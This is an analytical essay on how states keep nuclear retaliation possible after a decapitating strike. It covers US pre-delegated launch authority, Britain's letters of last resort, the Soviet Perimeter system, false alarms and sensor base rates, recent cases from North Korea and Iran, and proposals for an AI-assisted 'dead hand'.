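A government that fears decapitation can prepare to retaliate without automation by telling a few senior officers in peacetime that they may fire if nobody above them can give the order. The United States did so secretly for much of the Cold War. Most of the details come from documents that the National Security Archive, a private research institute in Washington, has pressed the government to declassify since the 1990s.

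### Eisenhower's instructions

The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) traces the policy to March 1956, when Eisenhower asked the State and Defense Departments for a statement on authorizing nuclear use in advance. Late that year he allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. He signed a broader authorization in May 1957, and officials took more than two years to turn it into orders for individual commanders.

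The orders to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the air force's nuclear bombers, permitted the use of nuclear weapons if "the urgency of time and circumstances" left no chance to get a decision from the president or someone acting in his place (Office of the Historian, *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*). The permission lapsed as soon as the commander could reach either of them. Commanders also had to make sure nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation".

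The heads of SAC and of the European and Atlantic commands were among those who held this authority. Feaver and Geers put the number at up to seven commanders between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. What they could do depended on what was under attack, as a summary by the National Security Archive explains:

| Situation | What a commander could do | Duty to consult the president |
|---|---|---|
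| Bombers or submarines about to attack the United States | Use nuclear weapons against them in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas | None |
| Major attack on American forces overseas | Use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but not against Soviet territory | Every effort consistent with preserving the command |
| Soviet strategic attack on the United States | SAC could strike Soviet territory | Every effort consistent with preserving the command |

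The instructions in the second row covered more than retaliation for a nuclear attack. In *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, Burr (2001) points out that they generally did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on American forces abroad. If Soviet-led armies had overwhelmed those forces in West Germany with tanks and aircraft, the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first. The instructions excluded small clashes. According to the National Security Archive (2001), the attack had to be on "major" forces and evidently intended to make them militarily ineffective.

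Eisenhower edited the drafts himself to close loopholes. He thought giving the authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". He did not want the top commanders to pass it down, for instance to the head of the Seventh Army in Europe, without his specific approval. He also insisted that a commander retaliating for an attack on the United States must know that a nuclear attack had occurred.

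Sources differ on how much Eisenhower worried about allies, on whose territory many of these weapons might explode. Feaver and Geers write that he became personally involved in this problem. They cite a June 1958 meeting at which he spoke of the weakness of coalitions and recalled Clausewitz's view that war is a political act. In Burr's reading of the same meeting, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles feared that allies would learn of the instructions and then restrict nuclear use or even expel American forces, while Eisenhower seemed unconcerned because only six or seven commanders would read them. The orders in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe* made nuclear use on or from foreign territory subject to agreements with the host government, "if any", so the clause did not protect an ally without an agreement.

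Kennedy left the instructions in force, and they still applied during the Cuban Missile Crisis. His aide McGeorge Bundy had warned him in January 1961 that a subordinate who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president might start a nuclear war. In January 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara worried that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and concluded that only the president should decide on retaliation. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that President Johnson approve an updated version of the instructions, for reasons that are not in the public record.

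The American government mainly wanted to make sure that retaliation would happen, and by keeping the delegation secret it was willing to give up most of its deterrent value. When the Republican candidate Barry Goldwater raised the subject in the 1964 election campaign, Johnson denied that any such authority existed. A Soviet planner who believed him would have had no extra reason to doubt that killing the president would prevent retaliation. General Thomas Power of SAC had, however, hinted at the delegation when he told Congress that he held "conditional authority" to use nuclear weapons.

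### Furtherance

The version Johnson approved in March 1964 was codenamed "Furtherance". The National Security Archive (2018) describes it as a plan in case of a Soviet surprise attack. Its instructions to commanders became public only in 2012, with the release of the National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting*, a record of a discussion between Johnson and his advisers on 14 October 1968. If the president was dead or missing, the existing orders required a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China.

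Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, adds that this applied even if the first attack was conventional or accidental, and regardless of which country had made it. A single Soviet missile fired by mistake could therefore have led to the destruction of China. Johnson's advisers proposed three changes:

- The response could go to either country instead of both, and it could be limited, in case the attack was small or accidental.
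- Commanders would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.
- They would receive two documents instead of one. The second, according to Burr, was a reference list of American nuclear agreements with other countries.

The national security adviser, Walt Rostow, called the changes essential and said of the old orders, "This was dangerous." The military chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the changes the next day.

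It is unclear how the orders became so sweeping. A February 1957 draft authorization, summarized in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, limited nuclear use to necessary military targets and to weapons of the necessary size and number. The instructions to SAC referred to retaliating against "the enemy identified as responsible". But the first unified American war plan, completed in 1960, provided for one massive attack on the whole Soviet bloc, including China. A later plan let the president withhold attacks on particular countries. Burr infers that the 1964 Furtherance instructions had no explicit provision for sparing China, so this flexibility may have depended on the president being alive.

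The episode also shows that advance orders can outlast the policy behind them. NATO had moved away from an "automatic" nuclear response in 1967, and McNamara had argued for more flexible plans years earlier, yet the old instructions stayed in force until the last months of Johnson's presidency. A commander acting for a dead president follows the orders as last revised, even where a president deciding during the crisis would have applied a newer policy.

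### Does the authority still exist?

Feaver and Geers report that in 1976 the United States planned to revoke some, if not all, of its pre-delegation provisions. It is not known how much of this plan the government carried out. Studies by Bruce Blair, an analyst at the Brookings Institution, indicate that pre-delegation continued at least through the late 1980s, so the government probably revoked only some of the provisions or later restored them.

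No declassified order from around 1993 confirms that the United States withdrew the rest, although the end of the Cold War would have been a natural time to do so. In 1998 unnamed sources told reporters that some elements still existed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, while the Clinton White House declined to comment. Burr wrote in 2012 that the public record still did not show whether pre-delegation had survived or plans for preserving the line of succession had replaced it.

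### Always, never and civilian control

Feaver treats the always/never dilemma as part of a trilemma, because American leaders also wanted much stricter civilian control over nuclear weapons than over conventional ones. Pre-delegation helps with "always". Its effect on civilian control is disputed, because elected leaders write the rules but officers apply them.

The main advantage of delegation is that killing the president or cutting his communications no longer disables the arsenal. The alternatives have serious weaknesses. Constitutional succession passes from the vice president to the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and then the cabinet, but a nuclear attack could kill many of these people at once, and few of the survivors would know the war plans. The president could try to escape, but a 1978 study by the Defense Science Board, an advisory panel to the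 Pentagon, found that a president in Washington could either stay in command until the attack killed him or try to get away, but not both.

Command could also pass automatically from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the highest-ranking officers. Feaver and Geers doubt that this would be constitutional, and they warn of "multiple presidents" if communications with different officials were restored and then lost again. Pre-delegation leaves legal authority with the president, who can make the conditions as narrow as he likes and resume command if contact returns. It also costs almost nothing, whereas a communications network that could survive every possible attack would be prohibitively expensive.

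The most serious objection to delegated release is that a commander who can issue a valid launch order without the president can also issue an improper one that looks valid to every subordinate. Delegation has to work when nobody can reach the political leadership, so the commander must already have everything needed to issue a valid order. A coded lock that only the president could open would defeat that purpose, which leaves the commander's integrity and judgment as the safeguard.

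In Burr's account, Eisenhower was confident that his commanders would follow the instructions. General Curtis LeMay, who led SAC for much of the 1950s, gave some reason to doubt this in 1957, when he told a presidential commission that if he saw the Soviets massing their aircraft for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. That would have been a first strike based on his own reading of the intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with Eisenhower's demand that commanders know an attack had occurred.

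Giving more commanders this authority makes retaliation more likely, but it also raises the risk of a wrongful launch. In an invented example, each commander has a 50% chance of surviving a surprise attack and a 0.1% chance each year of firing wrongly, and these chances are independent. The chance that at least one commander survives to order retaliation is 50% with one commander, 87.5% with three and 99.2% with seven. The yearly risk of a wrongful launch rises from 0.1% to about 0.3% and then 0.7%. Going from three commanders to seven therefore adds less than 12 percentage points to the chance of retaliation but more than doubles the risk of a mistake. A real attack would probably hit several headquarters at once, which would make the extra commanders even less useful. The example shows why Eisenhower had good reason to resist passing the authority further down.

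The conditions for release are also hard to write, because narrow ones may not fit the war that comes and broad ones leave much to an officer's interpretation. The Furtherance orders specified the response, but that response was wrong for an accidental attack.

Taking the authority back may be harder than granting it. It formally ends when contact with the president returns, but a commander may already have acted by then, or may be unable to tell who the president is. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* addressed part of this problem by requiring the commander to warn crews of manned aircraft that they might be recalled before reaching their targets, but a ballistic missile cannot be recalled after launch.

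### Why defensive weapons are a stronger case

In the 1950s and 1960s, American air defences included nuclear-armed missiles to destroy incoming bombers. The case for delegating authority to fire these was much stronger than for weapons aimed at the Soviet Union. A bomber is within range of a defensive missile only briefly, so a commander who waits for permission may lose the chance to fire. An hour's delay matters less for retaliation, provided that the weapons and somebody able to order their use survive.

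A mistaken release of defensive warheads would also have done less harm, because they would have exploded mainly over the United States and Canada rather than hitting enemy territory and provoking retaliation. Eisenhower considered their use against military targets far from civilians "a very much less serious matter", which explains why commanders did not have to consult him in those cases.

Delegating the release of air defence weapons was less serious but still carried risks. Canada had to accept the possibility of nuclear explosions overhead, and in March 1964 Johnson approved the release of American air defence warheads to Canadian forces if there was a surprise attack or the highest alert was declared. The interceptors that nearly took off from Volk airfield in 1962 because of a bear in Duluth carried nuclear air defence weapons. Feaver and Geers similarly prefer defensive uses when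 they consider delegated authority over cyber operations.

### The British alternative

The British letters of last resort deal with the same danger of decapitation. Unlike the United States, which hid the existence of its instructions, Britain makes it public that the letters exist and keeps only their contents secret. Feaver and Geers see this as a way to gain some deterrence without telling an enemy enough to defeat the arrangement.

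The British letters also apply in fewer circumstances. An American commander could use nuclear weapons while the president was alive but out of reach, or to save forces overseas from defeat. The letters apply only once an attack has removed both the prime minister and the designated alternate. This limit makes an officer less likely to escalate a war that the government is still trying to control. A false trigger is still possible, because a submarine commander who loses contact with London must decide whether the government has gone or communications have failed.

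The prime minister may also have written that the submarine should not retaliate, so the letters do not commit Britain to retaliation. They may still deter, because an attacker with so much to lose might not accept even a modest chance of retaliation. If deterrence fails, the prime minister's decision can still be not to retaliate, an outcome that was impossible under the Furtherance orders before October 1968 if commanders obeyed them.

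### War games with vulnerable command systems

A government might be more willing to delegate if it learned that an enemy could disable its command network. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) examined this with a war game that 580 people played in 115 teams, at locations including the Naval War College, Stanford, and sites in Norway and Argentina. Each team of four to six players acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour takes over a border region. In the second, it invades and mobilizes its nuclear forces.

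The researchers randomly told some teams that they had cyber access that could cut off the enemy's ability to launch nuclear weapons, and others that the enemy had such access to their own system. The remaining teams were told both things or neither. The two kinds of access were described almost identically, including the uncertainty about how long the access would last.

| | Access to the enemy's system only | Both | Weakness in own system only | Neither |
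|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put nuclear forces on alert, scenario 1 | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| Used nuclear weapons, scenario 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Used nuclear weapons, scenario 2 | 21% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

Fear of losing control did not drive teams to fire first. Among players whose own system was vulnerable and who had no access to the enemy's, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second believed the vulnerability made their side more restrained about nuclear use. Some doubted that their own weapons would work. The teams that used nuclear weapons were those with access to the enemy's system, although the numbers are small. If the four groups were about equal in size, 21% is only around six teams.

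Schneider and colleagues write that "many teams" that knew of a weakness chose to delegate or automate, and they quote several of the plans. One team intended to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Another wanted to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, had authority to retaliate if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. But in discussing this finding, they give no count and no comparison with teams that had no weakness. The game therefore shows that people will think of delegation as a remedy for a vulnerable command system, but not how much more often they choose it when they know of a weakness.

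The most worrying plan came from a team that had both the weakness and access to the enemy's system. The team told lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to inform the enemy of this rule. In the second scenario, 82% of the teams with access only, and 92% of those with both, used their access against the enemy's nuclear command. Many players considered this one of the less escalatory options. If the enemy had adopted the same rule, a successful attack of this kind would have met its condition for a nuclear strike.

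The teams did not play against each other, so the game could not show whether announcing such a rule would have prevented the cyber attack or turned it into a nuclear war. The players also ranged from students to senior officials, and only 16% reported nuclear expertise. Schneider and colleagues deliberately described a more effective cyber weapon than a state is likely to have, so the game tested an extreme case.

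### What "automatically" means in North Korea

The words "automatically and immediately" in North Korea's 2022 law could describe a strike ordered by human commanders, although they suggest a machine. Burr calls the American Furtherance strike "nearly automatic", and human commanders would have ordered it.

North Korea more plausibly relies on standing orders to officers than on a computer that decides when to launch. The 2026 constitution allows Kim Jong Un to delegate authority to the nuclear command organization, which would have little purpose if a computer were to decide. Standing orders are also simpler, since they need no sensors to detect that Kim is dead or cut off. But North Korea could have both, and public evidence does not show whether it has built a launch system connected to sensors, or which officers hold orders and under what conditions.

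The trigger is a greater concern than the mechanism. Under the law, an attack that endangers the command system is enough, even if Kim is alive and no nuclear weapon has exploded, so a conventional strike near a headquarters might seem to qualify. Officers with standing orders could at least ask what had happened, though the requirement to act "immediately" discourages them from taking long. The vague wording may help Pyongyang deter attacks, because South Korean and American planners cannot be certain which strikes would trigger a launch. The same uncertainty means they could trigger one unintentionally.

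### Iran after the killing of its leader

Iran is a recent wartime case, though one without nuclear weapons. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* reports that a strike killed Ali Khamenei, which Iranian media later confirmed. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit the port of Duqm in Oman and injured a foreign worker, The Jerusalem Post reported. Oman had been mediating between Tehran and Washington.

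Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi told Al Jazeera that day that the attack was "not our choice". The Arab Times' *Iran's military units are acting independently* (2026) quotes him as describing the units as "independent and somehow isolated" and saying they were acting on "general instructions" given in advance. He later connected this with "mosaic defence", which The National (2026) describes as a long-standing doctrine that lets local commanders make their own battlefield decisions if an attack disrupts or destroys the central leadership.

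Iranian units therefore probably had orders of this kind before the war and acted on them, but no independent evidence confirms that the Duqm attack in particular was a local decision. Araghchi had an obvious motive for saying so, since Iran had just struck a friendly mediator. He also said that Tehran had already told the armed forces to be careful about their targets, which suggests that the units were not completely cut off. The Washington Examiner's *Iranian drones strike Oman oil depot despite countries’ friendly relations* says only that delegated authority "may" explain earlier strikes on Oman, and mentions another theory.

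Later statements make it harder to attribute the wider campaign to isolated commanders. Dawn (2026) reported that Araghchi defended strikes near Gulf cities by saying American forces had moved from their bases into hotels, a defence that treats the targeting as deliberate. The National's *Live updates* (2026) reported that by 18 March Iran had fired more than 3,800 missiles and drones at the Gulf region, and many had struck civilian and energy infrastructure. An operation of that size could have combined central direction with local choice of targets, but outsiders cannot tell how much of each there was.

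The arrangement failed to deter the attack on Khamenei, and retaliation did not stop further attacks on the leadership. On 17 March Israel announced that it had killed Ali Larijani, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, and a commander of the Basij paramilitary force, as described in Michigan Public's *Israel says it killed two top Iranian commanders in targeted strike* (2026). This is weak evidence about nuclear delegation. The attackers may have fully expected Iran to retaliate and judged that they could withstand the retaliation, as in the earlier example of an attacker whose possible gain is large compared with its loss, but a nuclear reply would have changed that judgement.

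Iran's experience is more informative about how hard it can be to stop attacks. On 7 March President Masoud Pezeshkian announced a halt to attacks on neighbouring countries. He said the leadership had agreed on it the day before and passed the decision to the armed forces. The National still counted dozens of attacks on Gulf countries after the decision, including three attempts to strike a Saudi oilfield on the Saturday morning. Fortune (2026) also reported strikes on Bahrain, Saudi Arabia and Dubai.

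The order may not have reached every unit, or some commanders may have ignored it. Pezeshkian may also have lacked the power to enforce it, or Tehran may have changed its mind. Araghchi blamed President Trump, who had claimed that Iran had "surrendered" to its neighbours, for ending the opening almost immediately. The available reports do not settle which explanation is right. Whatever the reason, a Gulf government under fire could not rely on Pezeshkian's word that the attacks would end.

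This weakens the threat as well as the chance of peace, because a country that expects to be hit whatever it does has less reason to hold back. The Gulf states had said they would not allow attacks on Iran from their territory or airspace, and Iran struck them anyway. A machine that might fire even if the other side complies creates the same problem.

Subordinates who are given authority to fire in advance may still be unwilling or unable to use it. The Institute for the Study of War (2026) relayed an Israeli military claim that some Iranian missile crews had refused to go to their launch sites for fear of air strikes. The claim comes from a party to the war, but such refusals could happen.

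Trump announced a two-week ceasefire on 7 April. By 10 May, Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba, was issuing new instructions to the military, according to TASS's *Iranian supreme leader orders army to continue deterring adversaries*, so some central direction had returned, at least formally. Advance authority remains part of Iran's approach. 24 Chasa's *Моджтаба Хаменей* reports his order to respond immediately to any enemy threat, wherever it arises, and an adviser to the Revolutionary Guards' commander said in Minval Politika's *Моджтаба Хаменеи «развязал руки» иранской армии* that the forces now had full freedom of action to reply. The order also says that Iran will decide when and on what terms any new attack ends. Commanders can start the retaliation themselves, but to end it, the leadership in Tehran would still have to reach them and be obeyed.

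## Automatic release: nuclear retaliation triggered by sensors

An officer with standing orders may be dead, misinformed or unwilling to fire when required. In the 1970s Soviet engineers began work on Perimeter, a system that would rely partly on sensors and less on any one officer. It entered service in January 1985, and Western writers often call it the Dead Hand.

In *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026), Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, objects to how people use the names "Dead Hand" and "Perimeter". He uses "Dead Hand" for the general Soviet method of retaliating after a decapitating strike, and "Perimeter" for only one of several communication systems that support it. Most other writers call the whole arrangement Perimeter.

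### From activation to launch

In the version that most specialists now accept, the system works in five steps:

1. The leadership sends a "preliminary command", normally after the early-warning system has reported a missile attack. This opens the channels that can carry a launch order and allows at least one reserve command post to issue the order under certain conditions.
2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on the country's territory by measuring ground tremors, light, radiation and air pressure.
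3. The post checks whether it can still reach the General Staff, the military high command in Moscow. If it can, the decision stays with the leaders.
4. If there have been explosions and the link is dead, authority passes to the officers on duty in the post, deep underground.
5. The post launches command missiles, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. As they fly over the country, they broadcast the launch order to the nuclear missiles that have survived.

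*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes the first step in the most detail. In peacetime the equipment physically cannot carry out a launch order. To enable it, the leaders hold a conference call and use portable terminals to send the preliminary command. In Soviet times the call probably included the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Podvig thinks the threshold for sending the preliminary command is not very high, because it is not yet a launch order.

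The third step can also turn the system off. Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command, told *Wired* in 2009 that the system would shut down if the link to the General Staff kept working and no further signs of attack appeared for a set time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour.

The Soviet Union tested the last step on 13 November 1984. American intelligence tracked two missiles, fired 40 minutes apart, and noticed nothing unusual. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) later explained that a simulated war room in Leningrad had activated a radio station near Moscow, which sent a launch order to a command missile at the Kapustin Yar test site. That missile relayed the order from space to an SS-18, a heavy intercontinental missile, which flew from its silo in Kazakhstan to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula. The Russian outlet RBC gives a similar account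 but places the command missile near Polotsk. The test showed that the relay worked but could not show how the sensors would perform in a nuclear attack.

### How much was left to people

Blair's article made Perimeter public and described it as almost automatic. In his account, once the General Staff had activated the radio station, a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and electronic equipment handled the remaining steps. Yarynich, who had been Blair's source, later clarified that people in a protected command post made the final decision, according to *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026). By 2007, Blair himself was calling the system "semi-automatic".

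The journalist David Hoffman, who wrote *The Dead Hand*, a history of the late Cold War arms race, agrees with Yarynich. He says that three duty officers in a globe-shaped bunker decide whether to launch the command missiles. He says Soviet planners had also drawn up a system with no people in it, but thought it was crazy.

Former Soviet officials contradicted one another when the American contractor BDM interviewed them in the early 1990s. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* describes the interviews.

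| Official | Position | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Varfolomey Korobushin | Deputy chief of staff, Strategic Rocket Forces | The system existed and would launch all missiles automatically, but only after activation in a crisis |
| Vitaly Katayev | Communist Party adviser on strategic arms | It was operational by the early 1980s, but not completely automatic |
| Andrian Danilevich | General Staff adviser on doctrine | The Soviets considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous |
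| Viktor Surikov | Deputy director of a missile research institute | Engineers designed an automatic system, but Marshal Akhromeyev rejected it on Korobushin's advice |

According to Surikov, Korobushin advised against the system that Korobushin himself said existed. They may have been talking about different designs, or one of them may have misremembered.

A document from 1985 is better evidence than any of these recollections. In it Oleg Belyakov, head of the Communist Party's defence industry department, complained that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation had received too little attention. He is unlikely to have written this if the military had already adopted the idea. Even under the proposal, the leadership would have switched to automatic mode only in a "threatening period" before a war, and would have told the adversary. Podvig concludes that the Soviet system never operated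 in this mode, but adds that outsiders do not know how much freedom the officers in the reserve post had.

Perimeter was a form of delegated release if the officers were free to refuse, with sensors controlling when they received the authority to launch. If they had to turn a key whenever a red light came on, they were part of the mechanism and release was in effect automatic. Podvig asks whether it then matters if an operator turns the key or the signal goes straight to the circuit.

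Having officers in the bunker may matter somewhat, because people do not always follow procedure. In the 1970s the Rocket Forces' command centre sent out a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division raised its readiness as the procedure required, while the others recognized the error. The bunker officers would find it harder to recognize an error, because by the time they held launch authority they would have lost contact with Moscow and their instruments would already be indicating nuclear explosions.

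### A reason to wait, and a secret

Yarynich argued that Perimeter made nuclear war by mistake less likely. A leader who hears that missiles are coming and expects to die in the attack may feel forced to launch on warning. With Perimeter, the leader could instead activate the system and wait. If the warning was false, there would be no explosions and so no launch, while a real attack would bring retaliation even if the leader was dead.

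The argument fits the rest of Soviet planning. Podvig finds that from the early 1970s Soviet forces mainly prepared to absorb an attack and then retaliate, partly because their radars could not detect missiles early enough for a true launch on warning. In one document, planners assumed that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. According to a Soviet note on Podvig's website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019), it is the arrival of the first warheads that definitively establishes an attack.

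It is not known whether Perimeter calmed anyone. Documents published by National Security Archive (2018) show that concern about war reached the Politburo and the General Staff in the autumn of 1983, so there were fears it might have relieved, but the public record contains no crisis in which a leader activated Perimeter and then waited. Activation also adds risk, because once the preliminary command has been sent, an accidental nuclear explosion that also cut communications could meet the remaining conditions. A leader who trusted the system might send that command sooner.

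Critics often point out that the Soviet Union lost Perimeter's deterrent effect by keeping the system secret. Yarynich considered the secrecy "utter stupidity", according to an obituary in West Hawaii Today (2012), because Perimeter could deter only an adversary who knew about it. Secrecy does not affect the calming argument in the same way, because a Soviet leader could wait more confidently whether or not Washington had heard of Perimeter.

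Podvig notes that the Soviet Union never tried to explain its emphasis on delayed retaliation to the United States, and doubts that Washington would have believed it. When Moscow pledged in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, the reaction was largely sceptical. Moscow also had a practical reason for secrecy, because an enemy who knew where the command posts and antennas were could try to destroy them first.

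### The American rockets that carried human orders

The United States also put radio transmitters on rockets. The air force operated the Emergency Rocket Communications System from the 1960s until 1991, eventually using Minuteman missiles based in Missouri. If an attack had destroyed the normal channels, a crew would have recorded the launch order and fired a rocket to broadcast it to bombers, submarines and missile crews.

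The hardware closely resembled Perimeter's, but the American system had no sensors that could create an order, so someone with authority had to issue one first. The order also went to crews, who had to validate it before firing, whereas the Soviet command missiles could launch silo-based missiles without their crews. The American rockets therefore solved only the problem of communicating an order. In case the president was dead, the United States relied on pre-delegation, which Blair called its own version of the doomsday machine, with "less technical gadgetry" and more people holding launch authority.

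### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

No false alarm has set off a nuclear weapon, but sensor systems have several times reported attacks that were not happening. On 9 November 1979, screens at American command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had entered the live warning system. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

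On 3 June 1980 a faulty computer chip worth less than a dollar made the screens again show incoming missiles, in numbers that kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that the sensors had detected nothing. The same fault produced another alarm three days later. In both years the sensors worked correctly, and the errors arose in the computers that processed and passed on the information. An automatic weapon connected to those computers would therefore have received a convincing report of an attack.

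On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites falsely reported several missile launches from the United States. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow shortly after midnight, at a time of high tension over new missiles in Europe. A book extract in Engadget's *Hitting the Books* attributes the error to sunlight reflecting off a cloud. Petrov looked for visual confirmation, found none, and judged the alarm false. He also thought a real American attack would have involved far more than a handful of missiles.

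Accounts differ on what he did next. According to BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he breached his instructions by deciding not to report the launches to his superiors. Podvig writes that Petrov did report to them, and told them the alarm was false. Podvig praises this decision on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), but doubts that Petrov literally averted a nuclear war. Petrov could not launch anything. If he had passed on the alarm as real, the leaders might have sent a preliminary command, but under the usual procedure they would then have waited for explosions, which would not have come.

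If that is correct, the slow procedure protected the world at least as much as Petrov did. A rule to launch on the report of satellites that mistake sunlight for missiles would have been far more dangerous. Automating the later stage, as Perimeter did, is safer because its sensors look for nuclear explosions, which a false warning does not produce.

### How often an alarm is real

Even a very good sensor gives mostly false alarms if the event it detects is rare enough. Suppose that a real attack has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening on any given day, that a sensor detects 99% of attacks, and that it gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. These figures are invented. The chance that an alarm is real is

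(0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1%. The reason is easier to see with whole numbers. In 10 million days there would be about 100 attacks, of which the sensor would detect 99, and about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of some 10,100 alarms would be real. An automatic weapon that fired at every alarm would start about a hundred wars by mistake for each attack it answered.

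Adding a second sensor of the same quality greatly reduces false alarms if both must signal an attack before release. If their errors are independent, they give a false alarm together on only 1 day in a million, and about 91% of joint alarms are real. However, the pair misses about 2% of attacks, compared with 1% for a single sensor. If either sensor were enough to trigger release, the system would miss only 1 attack in 10,000 but would have roughly twice as many false alarms as a single sensor, so choosing between the two rules involves the always/never dilemma.

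The improvement depends heavily on the two sensors' false alarms being independent. In the last two rows below, a small share of each sensor's false alarms comes from a common cause that affects both sensors at once.

| Condition for an alarm | Attacks detected | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99% | 1 day in 1,000 | 1% |
| Two sensors, errors independent | 98% | 1 day in 1,000,000 | 91% |
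| Two sensors, 1% of false alarms shared | 98% | 1 day in 91,000 | 47% |
| Two sensors, 10% of false alarms shared | 98% | 1 day in 9,900 | 9% |

Two sensors may fail for the same reason if they share a power supply, a software library or a computer that combines their data. In 1979 and 1980, officers could expose the error only because they consulted the satellites and radars separately. An enemy who wants to deceive the system will try to deceive both sensors at once, so their errors will not be independent.

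A missile attack on Moscow would meet both of Perimeter's main conditions, nuclear explosions and a dead link to Moscow, but so might a single nuclear accident at a command centre or a terrorist bomb. The sensors would correctly detect the explosion, but their data could not show who caused it or whether more would follow. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate against a single detonation, on the assumption that it was accidental. An automatic system would need a rule for a single detonation in advance.

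The calculation does support the Soviet decision to activate the system only in a crisis. In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack on a given day might rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, and an alarm from a single sensor would then be real about half the time. But crises also bring exercises, military movements and nervous operators. If false alarms became ten times as frequent, the chance that an alarm was real would fall to 9%.

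### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

In August 2019, *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, by the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019), called for the United States to develop an equivalent system. They argued that Russian and Chinese weapons were reducing the time a president would have to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order. They listed hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear-armed cruise missiles and AI weapons among the causes of this "attack-time compression". They proposed an AI-based command system that would detect an attack and direct the response at machine speed, using decisions that leaders had made beforehand.

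They repeated the argument about five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. By then China was rapidly expanding its arsenal, Russia had invaded Ukraine and suspended its participation in the New START arms control treaty, and North Korea was building more weapons. They wrote that nobody knows whether the American system would let a president make a timely and accurate decision in the minutes after a launch or a detonation. They called their proposal only a partial answer.

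The best argument for automatic release is that the existing arrangement has a weakness too. A president with six minutes, incomplete information and no experience of such a decision may choose badly or not at all, and an enemy who expects this may be more willing to attack. A response planned calmly in advance could be better than one chosen in panic.

The reaction was mostly unfavourable. In *Strangelove redux*, Field (2019) pointed out the "eerie similarities" with the Soviet system and summed up the idea as giving AI control of the launch button. Jack Shanahan, who then led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in September 2019 that he supported wide military use of AI but hesitated over nuclear command and control. Horowitz and colleagues judged the same year that machine learning was not mature enough to operate without human control in nuclear operations. They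 also doubted that cautious government bureaucracies would be among the first to adopt it.

Two other objections seem stronger than the comparison with *Dr. Strangelove*. The United States keeps missile submarines at sea that can retaliate hours or days after an attack, so shorter warning times endanger the president and the land-based missiles but do not force anyone to fire within minutes. And if the danger is that nobody will be left to give the order, a surviving commander who was given authority in advance can decide more slowly, and with better information, than an automatic system.

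The second objection is that the American system could act on a false warning. Perimeter's main safeguard is that it waits for nuclear explosions. The American proposal borrows the Soviet system's name but could easily lose this safeguard, because a system meant to make up for a lack of time would be most useful before any explosions, when it would have only warning data. Such data was wrong in 1979, 1980 and 1983. The system would be safer if it waited for detonations, but it would then do little about the lack of time.

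### What machine learning could improve

Computers have helped to interpret warning data for decades. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish older systems, which follow if-then rules written by experts, from machine-learning systems, which derive their own rules from examples. Rule-based systems are reliable in predictable settings but often do badly in new ones. A machine-learning system might combine satellite, radar and communications data more quickly, recognize patterns that nobody thought to write a rule for, such as sunlight on clouds, and find signs of launch preparations earlier. If it gives leaders a few extra minutes, it could make a hasty decision less likely.

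Fewer false alarms would also help, though less than one might expect. In the one-sensor example, a tenfold reduction raises the chance that an alarm is real from 1% to 9%, and a hundredfold reduction, which would be a great technical achievement, raises it to about 50%. Even then, an automatic weapon would fire by mistake about as often as in response to an attack.

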